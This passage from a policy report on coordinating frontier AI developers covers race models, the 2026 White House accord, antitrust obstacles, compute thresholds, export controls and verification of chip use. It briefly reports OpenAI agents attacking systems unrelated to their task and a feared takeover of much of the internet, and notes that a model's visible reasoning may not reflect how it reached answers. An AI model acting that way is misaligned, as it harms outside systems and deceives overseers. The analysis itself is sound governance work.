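If teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(n·e), up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams makes cutting safety more attractive, because a small cut raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but does harm only if that team wins, which happens 1/n of the time.

If every team knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. With more teams, the best two are usually closer together, so the winner is less careful. The table uses μ = 1 and e = 0.5, so a team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own.

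| Teams | Risk of disaster if teams know nothing | Risk if teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |

Information about the teams' relative positions raises the risk most when there are few teams. Two teams without it can both be careful, but a team that learns it is barely ahead has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. The risk falls if skill varies more than in this example, because the best team is then more likely to have a comfortable lead.

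*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team's expected payoff in this model as the winner's average safety multiplied by a factor that depends only on n and e. So an agreement to take full precautions would make three informed teams 2.1 times better off on average, and ten teams 5.5 times better off. With more developers, an agreement is more valuable but also harder to keep.

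The teams in this model can't make agreements, so the finding about information doesn't show that developers who can make them should be kept from seeing each other's progress. Secrecy makes it easier to cheat on an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that share a risk of disaster, in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) likewise assumes that rivals see a developer's internal capabilities only after a delay. This delay matters in practice because leading companies hold back some of their best models.

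Researchers disagree about whether fear of disaster is enough to restrain developers. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each side expects the other to deploy a dangerous system if it doesn't do so itself. Each therefore expects the same harm from disaster whether or not it deploys, so the two race however large that harm is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation is in everyone's interest, because winning may not give a decisive advantage and racing itself adds to the risk, for example by making nuclear conflict more likely and leaving less time for safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's result falls between the two, since low risk sustains a perpetual race in their model and high risk rules it out.

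If ten developers each contribute equally to the risk, one that holds back removes only a tenth of it but bears the whole commercial cost of its restraint. The number of developers matters less if a careless developer mostly harms itself. *To regulate or not* (2019) models that case, in which developers that skip precautions move faster but risk a setback that falls only on them. A company whose model leaks customers' data faces a risk of this kind, but if its model helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm extends far beyond the company.

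### Who signs and who has to comply

The number of parties to an agreement can be much smaller than the number of developers it has to bind. In late 2026 the three leaders are American, and most of their closest followers are American or Chinese. Ten companies making an agreement among themselves would each need a δ of at least 0.90. If the United States and China made the agreement instead and bound their companies by law, each would need a δ of only 0.50, assuming the two countries were equal parties.

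This doesn't remove the problem of the other eight. Each government would have to find out whether its own companies were complying and trust the other government to enforce the rules at home. A government might also ignore a breach if the company responsible was giving it a strategic advantage. And states may value a lead differently from companies. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models a race between two states in which the one behind may overtake the leader, so the leader can't assume that its advantage will last while it takes precautions.

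Still, a law has the advantage of applying to companies that would never have signed a contract. A small American developer with little to lose if coordination broke down could stay out of a voluntary agreement, but it would have to obey an act of Congress.

### How long the leaders could slow down alone

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped improving their models and everyone else continued at the leaders' previous pace, Moonshot would catch up after about three months, Amazon after about six and DeepSeek after about eight, based on the measured lags. The leaders' unreleased models might give them a little longer. A three-month pause would therefore need only the leaders to take part, but a nine-month pause would need the followers too.

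Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't get around this. If the leaders continue at a fraction f of their old pace, a follower L months behind catches up after

L/(1 − f) months

If the leaders slow to half speed, a three-month lead over a follower lasts six months. In that time they delay their own progress by three months, the same as if they had stopped completely. However gradually they slow down, they can delay their progress only by the length of their lead before the follower passes them.

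In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for AI safety research. To gain one year without being overtaken, the leaders would need the agreement of every developer less than a year behind. That probably includes Meta, SpaceX, Amazon and several Chinese companies.

The result changes if followers depend on the leaders' work, because they would slow down once they had caught up. Suppose the leaders stop for a year and the nearest follower is three months behind, with a tenth of their research compute. It catches up after three months. In Greenblatt's model, it would then find new methods at 35% of the old pace. If its overall progress slows to the same rate, it adds about three months' worth of progress in the remaining nine months. The leaders would lose their lead, but the frontier would move forward by only about three months that year instead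 of twelve.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this kind of dependence to argue for starting with American rules. Slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. *America First* considers whether the United States could slow down without any agreement, since in its view no other country can produce a frontier model. Anthropic stresses China's dependence on American compute. It warns that Chinese firms could catch up and even overtake if they keep finding ways to get that compute, though Anthropic competes with these firms and so has an interest in tighter controls.

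These arguments are stronger for Chinese followers than for Meta and Amazon, which have plenty of their own compute. But American law could bind Meta and Amazon. An American law therefore looks more promising than an agreement among the three leading companies, provided that Chinese developers are as dependent as the distillation evidence suggests. If they aren't, the law would gain only a few months before a Chinese company took the lead.

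### What companies and governments have agreed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text has fewer than 400 words and makes four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies promise strong internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and on models that hack other systems in unintended ways. They also promise that an outside auditor will check those controls and a board committee will review the results.

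Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chip maker Nvidia signed. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but did not sign. The accord covers all three leaders and five of the seven organisations outside government that could plausibly afford to join them, but no Chinese company.

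The original text set no deadlines or penalties. In December the six companies accepted some deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. In the White House's wording, the companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

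Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. None of those steps limits how fast a company can improve its models, so a company gains little by breaking the accord. If all six meet their deadlines, that will be weak evidence that they could keep a promise that made them fall behind their competitors. The audits could still help a later agreement, because an outside auditor would already know each company's systems.

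Amodei's essay, published two weeks before the accord, asks for much more. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
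- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without knowing what its rivals would do. The other two steps need other parties. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. But Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that every company observed would tend to preserve their current ranking, so the leader has a commercial reason to propose one. That motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it gives the companies behind a reason to want different terms.

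In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Such a law would bind American companies whether or not they agreed with Amodei. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

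Five months earlier the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, had sounded more open to a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Institute's statement that Anthropic expected to slow or pause if rivals "at or near the frontier" did the same and could prove it. The Institute wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. How hard this is to achieve depends on what "near" means. Few companies outside the United States would have to join if it means within three months of the leaders, but several would if it means within a year, and any one of them could then prevent the pause by refusing.

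OpenAI's charter contains a different condition about rivals. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Keeping this promise would remove one competitor from the race at its most dangerous point. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival deserved its help, and two companies with equal models could each wait for the other to give way. Altman said in September that OpenAI was already pacing its progress, sometimes by not training a model, but a company that does this alone can reverse the decision at any time.

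Contacts between the United States and China have produced less. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis without slowing either side's progress. Trump said soon afterwards that he had not wanted to do anything with China on AI "because we're leading". In his view, the race would have no second place. If he means this, the lasting share s in the repeated game is close to 1, and no agreement to slow down could hold.

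### Competition law as an obstacle

Companies that agree to slow down together may also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks like one of these, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

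The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead considers several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but the companies have little reason to trust each other. A formal agreement carries the most risk. A version in which each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still limit what another could sell. To prove that an agreement exists, a plaintiff would use the features that make it work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties.

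An appeal to safety might not help. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more sympathetically because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and for damages of three times the loss.

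This legal suspicion is well founded. The condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/N originally described price-fixing, and it implies that three companies can keep prices high more easily than ten. A safety agreement is therefore easiest to keep in the same markets where cooperation poses the greatest risk to customers. A pause would even resemble a cartel in its effects, since the leaders would avoid the cost of the next round of training while still selling their current models.

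*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination* notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to say what cooperation they would allow. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened an inquiry into guidance on agreements between competitors. Guidance would reduce the legal risk, but state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He considers this the least likely option in the near term.

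### How the three scenarios change the chances of agreement

If scaling continues, an agreement among the leaders would need only two or three parties, each with a δ of at least 0.50 to 0.67. But the temptation to cheat would be very strong. On METR's figures for task length, a company that kept working through a four-month pause could end it with a model that could complete tasks more than twice as long as its rivals' models could. If that model also sped up the company's research, its lead could grow after the others resumed, and in that case even patient developers defect.

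If Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, governments would also have little time to negotiate. The one benefit of waiting is that followers should fall further behind as leaders' budgets grow, so an agreement among the leaders alone could last longer before anyone caught up. Governments can therefore attempt a harder negotiation now that includes the followers, or wait for an easier one that may come too late.

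If progress slowed because extra compute added less capability, negotiators would have more time. The number of leaders might double from three to six in Sutton's model, which would raise the discount factor δ needed to sustain an agreement to 0.83. But cheating would also bring smaller gains, at least in abilities that have a ceiling, because another year of secret work would barely improve the model. Developers would still be tempted to cheat to get better at long projects, where small gains in reliability add up.

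If the slowdown came from a loss of funding instead, there might be fewer parties, but they would be less patient. A developer that would normally value next year's dollar at 90 cents would value it at only 72 cents if it had a one in five chance of closing before then. If a breach takes a year to detect, that level of patience is enough to sustain an agreement among three developers but not among four. A shortage of chips would reduce the temptation to cheat, because a company that cheated could not quickly get the compute to benefit from it.

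The shift to inference could produce the most parties to an agreement. In the earlier Cournot example, lower training costs made room for ten developers instead of four, which would raise the necessary δ from 0.75 to 0.90. A developer that broke an agreement by running its model for longer would gain an advantage within days, but rivals could do the same almost as fast. Because the lead would be short, the simple price game describes this case better than it describes a race to train larger models. Negotiators would have little warning of any single jump in ability, and a pause that covered only new training runs would not prevent such a jump.

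Inference used inside training would make agreement much harder. Fixed costs would stay high and there would still be few leading developers, but a company could spend a pause generating training data and running its models on hard problems, and its next model would benefit. It could do this on the same chips it uses to serve customers, so its rivals might not find out until the model was on sale.

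## What it means for compute thresholds and chip controls

A law can bind developers that would never sign an agreement, but it has to define which developers it covers. The main laws on frontier AI do this partly by how much compute a developer uses in training. American export controls also rely on compute, by limiting which countries can buy the best chips. How well either works depends on how many organisations can build dangerous models and how much compute they need.

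### Why governments regulate compute

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments use compute as a rough proxy for risk. Regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Compute is easy to quantify, and a very large training run needs an expensive, visible data centre and scarce chips that only a few firms supply. Rules for the largest runs also leave small companies alone. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that scaling laws let regulators predict roughly how good the next model will be.

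### The tests now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

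California, New York and Illinois share a different pair of tests. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, all frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large ones must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

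The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires large developers to register with the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

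All three states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training compute, but none has a separate rule for distillation. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended text drops that clause, so the law does not cover a follower that trains its model on the answers of a leader's model and uses less than 10^26 FLOP. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law also does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them.

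### Fixed thresholds

A fixed compute threshold becomes cheaper to cross every year. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. At $10–15 million per megawatt per year, that costs roughly $90–130 million, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much. If computing power per dollar keeps rising 30% a year, the 10^26 run will cost about $30–45 million by the end of 2030.

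The European threshold has already proved both too broad and too narrow to identify the leading developers. By mid-2025 it covered models from Aramco and Inflection, which were not among the leaders, but Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP included none from DeepSeek. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP still covers only a handful of models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

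Belfield assumed that governments would raise thresholds over time so that they applied only to a few systems. None of these laws raises its threshold automatically. The AI Act (text on ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments wanted one. California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

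### Thresholds that move with the largest run

A law could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. The number of developers it covered would then depend only on how many kept their training compute within a factor of ten of the leader's.

But nobody outside the companies knows the size of the largest run. The largest with a public estimate, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the cutoff at 5 × 10^25, half the American threshold. If the outside guesses of 1.3 × 10^27 are right, the cutoff would be 1.3 × 10^26. A developer might not know before training whether the law would apply to its model. California's law requires reviewers to consider whether developers can know this in advance, along with how simple a definition is and whether outsiders can check it.

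Unlike a fixed threshold, a moving one would also stop covering models that are still dangerous. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, a similar model will still be able to in 2030, when it may be far behind the frontier and many more developers can build such a model.

A threshold set in dollars permits more compute each year, but it rises more slowly than compute at the frontier. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that also cost at least $100 million in compute. That amount buys about 30% more computing each year, while frontier training compute has historically grown more than fourfold a year. A cost test therefore excludes companies that reach a compute threshold only because chips got cheaper, but it covers more developers as their budgets grow.

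### Rules aimed at companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

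They argue that training compute is becoming harder to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed runs, the compute used to generate training data, and learning that continues after release. It might also have to decide how to treat a small model whose design came from a larger model that the law covers. Companies could exploit the answers to stay just below the threshold. A spending test avoids these questions, but Google and Meta would have to decide how much of their chip costs to count as AI research, because they use the same kinds of chips for other products.

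A company-wide rule can also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a valuable training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The law also wouldn't have to define when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company could report on all its models at regular intervals.

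The state laws already go partly in this direction, since training a single model above 10^26 FLOP gives a company duties about how it manages risk. Their revenue test is a weaker guide to who is at the frontier. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would escape the heavier duties, while a company like Aramco would face them once it trained one sufficiently large model. New York's law originally used compute spending, but the state switched to revenue to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

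A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few firms. A spending test may also miss capable developers with small budgets. Z.ai and MiniMax together spent under $680 million on compute in 2025, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent, so neither is likely to have reached the $1 billion limit. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind the frontier on cyberattacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier, beyond making critical infrastructure more resilient.

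The table roughly estimates how many developers each test would cover. The first three rows convert the published forecasts of model counts into developer counts. The two fixed-threshold rows assume 2.75 models per developer, which probably makes their counts too high because developers accumulate models over time.

| Test | Scaling continues | Scaling slows | Spending shifts to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
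| 10^25 FLOP, by 2028 | Up to 60 | Up to 40 | Most developers, but not the most efficient followers |
| 10^26 FLOP, by 2030 | Up to 85 | Up to 22 | Fewer than if training runs keep growing |
| A tenth of the largest run, in 2030 | 4–9 | 1–3, or more if low costs attract entrants | More each year that the largest run stays the same size |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | About 10, plus any large company that trains one big model | About 10 | About 10, if their training runs are large enough |
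| $1 billion a year on AI research | 5–10 American firms, then more as budgets grow | 5–10 or fewer | 5–10, if research budgets stay high |

If scaling continues, a spending test works best, because the most dangerous models will come from the companies with the largest budgets. If scaling slows, more developers will be able to build models nearly as capable as the leaders', and a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss most of them. A low fixed threshold would cover more of these developers, but the regulator would need enough staff to supervise dozens of companies.

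### How inference weakens training thresholds

Caputo uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the most that developers can achieve by scaling up pretraining alone. If the leading developers could not get past it, others would catch up. The leaders would buy fewer chips for pretraining, chips would become cheaper, and some of the leaders' researchers would leave to found new companies. Investors might spread their money over many small developers instead of backing one large one. Regulators could then no longer rely on knowing which few companies to watch.

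Caputo wrote in early 2025, and the chip market has not developed this way since. Developers found other uses for their chips, and rental prices rose in 2026. Caputo had allowed for this, noting that a shortage of chips for inference could preserve the large companies' advantage.

The shift also weakens thresholds without adding new developers. *The Inference Gap*, an ICML 2026 poster by Caparelli Piochi, gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Training it took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold of 10^25, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. By Ord's rule of thumb, making a model's answers about 27 times as long improves performance as much as ten times the pretraining compute. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with just under 10^26, though probably not like a much larger one.

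The American laws count compute used for reinforcement learning, so they cover some of what Ord calls inference-during-training. None of the training thresholds includes the compute a model uses to answer customers.

Caparelli Piochi identifies two further problems. A safety test that gives a model little time to think may miss what it can do with more, and auditors often can't see a model's reasoning or trust that the visible text reflects how it reached its answer. Agents make all of this worse, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to a model. The poster proposes three repairs:

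- Developers declare the most reasoning a customer can request in a single call.
- They test for dangerous abilities at that maximum.
- They keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request.

Testing at the maximum effort setting looks the most useful of these, but it is expensive, since the highest setting can cost ten times as much per task as the lowest. The tests would have to cover whole tasks, because a limit per call is a poor guide to what an agent can do over hundreds of calls. The poster acknowledges that developers of open-weight models can't control how others run them, and that its repairs don't cover distillation. The repairs also don't determine which developers a law should cover. A developer below the training threshold would have to run these tests only if the law covered it in another way, such as through the Commission's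 power to designate models.

Caputo suggests counting all the compute used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies would report unusually heavy inference to regulators, unless the customer was trusted. This would be more intrusive than monitoring training, because someone would have to find out what the customer was doing. Heavy use may also be harmless, because a popular model's ordinary answers can use more compute in total than its pretraining. Caputo warns that the amount of compute might not distinguish dangerous uses from others at all.

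Caputo also considers controls on sensitive data, such as biological data that could make a model more dangerous, and rejects broad controls on new methods because ideas leak quickly and such rules would stifle research. A more practical proposal is for governments to provide cheap, automated safety tests, which would help them supervise a larger number of small developers.

### What export controls can achieve

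The long-term effect of American export controls depends on whether the abilities that matter have a ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues that if an ability such as software engineering or synthetic biology has no ceiling, a few wealthy actors will probably keep the best versions of it.

If export controls hold a rival to a tenth of the leaders' compute, it stays 10.5 months behind at Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates. That delay matters less each year on an exam, because both sides approach full marks. But at the pace METR measured for task length, the rival's models stay limited to tasks 13% as long as those the leaders' models can complete. If the rival's compute also shrinks by a quarter each year relative to the leaders', after three years it will be 14 months behind and its models will complete tasks only 6% as long.

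A government worried about weapons needs different policies for pathogens and cyberattacks. Once a model can give complete and correct instructions for making a known pathogen, a better model adds little, so export controls only provide time to prepare defences. In cyberattacks, a better model can find flaws that the defender's model missed, so a lead could stay valuable for as long as it lasted.

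Chinese developers' results in 2026 partly fit this pattern. On general tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the leaders in early December. The gap was larger on long or difficult cyber tasks, such as the simulated 32-step network attack on which Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models. But a 32-step attack also has a ceiling, so Chinese models may soon complete it too. If the argument is right, a gap would then remain on longer attacks, which these tests don't measure.

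It is also hard to tell how much of the gap comes from a shortage of chips. Moonshot may have concentrated on coding, and distillation has probably helped Chinese developers keep up despite the export controls. Their average lag since 2023 has been seven months, and recent estimates are mostly at or below that, so their disadvantage, measured in months, looks more steady than growing.

China has had about a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022. If it still did at the end of 2025, it had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to what OpenAI alone was using. Chinese developers are short of compute partly because they share these chips with each other and with everyone else in China who uses AI. If the government gave most of the chips to one developer, China might have one leader and far fewer followers. Export controls are therefore more likely to limit the number of Chinese developers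 near the frontier than to keep them all out.

Caputo expects export controls to become less effective if progress comes from better methods or data instead of larger training runs. That may happen, but a Chinese developer that matched the leaders' methods would still need chips for reinforcement learning and for serving long answers to its customers.

### Control over the supply of chips

Even if dozens of companies build frontier models, they will depend on a few suppliers. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts trade in equipment that could help make nuclear weapons. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips.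 Governments could then pressure every developer through a few manufacturers.

Controlling new chips works only while dangerous models need a lot of them. Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if scaling laws failed, if better methods greatly reduced the compute required, or if developers could spread training over many small sites. Such controls can now limit only runs much larger than 10^26 FLOP, because the chips in operation at the end of 2025 could carry out more than 500 runs of that size at once.

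Chip controls would take effect faster if the world's stock of AI compute were growing quickly. If the stock kept tripling every year, chips sold before an agreement would make up only a ninth of the total after two years, and a developer that couldn't buy new ones would quickly fall behind. If scaling slowed and the stock grew by only 20% a year, the old chips would make up about 70% of the total after two years.

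A second source of chips would weaken the agreement in any scenario. Huawei already makes chips for Chinese data centres. If Chinese factories could make enough advanced chips for a leading developer, American control over the rest of the supply would no longer be enough, and the agreement would need China's consent.

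## What it means for verifying an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want to verify that the other was complying, without relying on its word. If the agreement limits compute, a verifier has to establish where the AI chips are, who uses them, and whether they are training new models or serving existing ones. How hard this is depends on how many sites are large enough to break the agreement.

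So far the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. In September 2026 they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" alongside their channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

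### Declarations and inspections

Under most proposals, each country would first declare its chips and data centres. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the declaration. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspection as an established and highly effective way to confirm where chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates it as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously.

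Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). This holds whether the site has 10,000 chips or 500,000.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on the number of developers. In the repeated-game example, the other developers had to notice a breach within seven months if there were three developers in total and within about eight weeks if there were ten, so yearly inspections would be too infrequent.

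Closer monitoring has been tried in arms control. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years. With thirty inspectors per site, thirty AI sites would need 900 inspectors, and a thousand sites would need 30,000. Qualified people would also be hard to hire, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

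Inspections of declared sites can't find undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once relied heavily on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency now draws on a wider range of information about each country.

### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, seven of which include a registry. No central registry exists yet, but Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the United States create one. New chips would be fairly easy to register because few companies make them.

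Older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If those were all H100s in one place, they could perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about seven times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. That is an upper limit, since the chips probably have many owners.

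A registry is more useful if the chips' locations can be checked. A server at a known location can send a signal to a chip, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the servers. Researchers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method works only once the chips are installed and connected, so it can't track them during shipping.

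American law may soon require some kind of location check for chips. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers might add to the Senate's defence bill. The semiconductor industry's association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this publicly.

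A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, because cloud companies rent chips to customers far away. Exporters already check the identity of buyers. Audits of how much computing capacity a cloud company provides to each customer would reveal more, but Avellar and Grunewald list them among the methods that export enforcement doesn't yet use.

### Finding undeclared sites

A country can use satellites to search for data centres in another country without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need. They rely on one study, in which an image classifier found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than public research. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that verifiers couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000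 H100s.

Electricity records can also reveal a large, constant demand for power, but the verifier needs local utilities to cooperate. Both methods are less useful for smaller sites because there are many more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2023 estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, most of which have nothing to do with frontier AI.

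Epoch AI already uses satellite images, building permits and company documents to catalogue the largest AI data centres. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, the sites it has identified hold about 15% of frontier AI chips, although Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't, such as a false declaration or the purpose of a secret project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, notes in its *Summary* (2026) that whistleblower programmes have helped to expose misconduct in other sensitive industries. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protections for whistleblowers. These protections are likely to work better for companies than for governments, because few countries would protect someone who told a rival about a secret state laboratory. Smaller sites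 also employ fewer people who could come forward.

### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector with full access to a data centre could tell training from serving but would also learn the developer's secrets. Researchers are therefore trying to build systems that can prove a particular claim without revealing anything else.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes one such system. Devices on the data centre's network record what the chips send each other, and the developer commits to these records so that it can't change them later. The verifier then checks a random sample on computers with no outside connection, for example by rerunning the declared model on the same input to see whether it gives the same answer.

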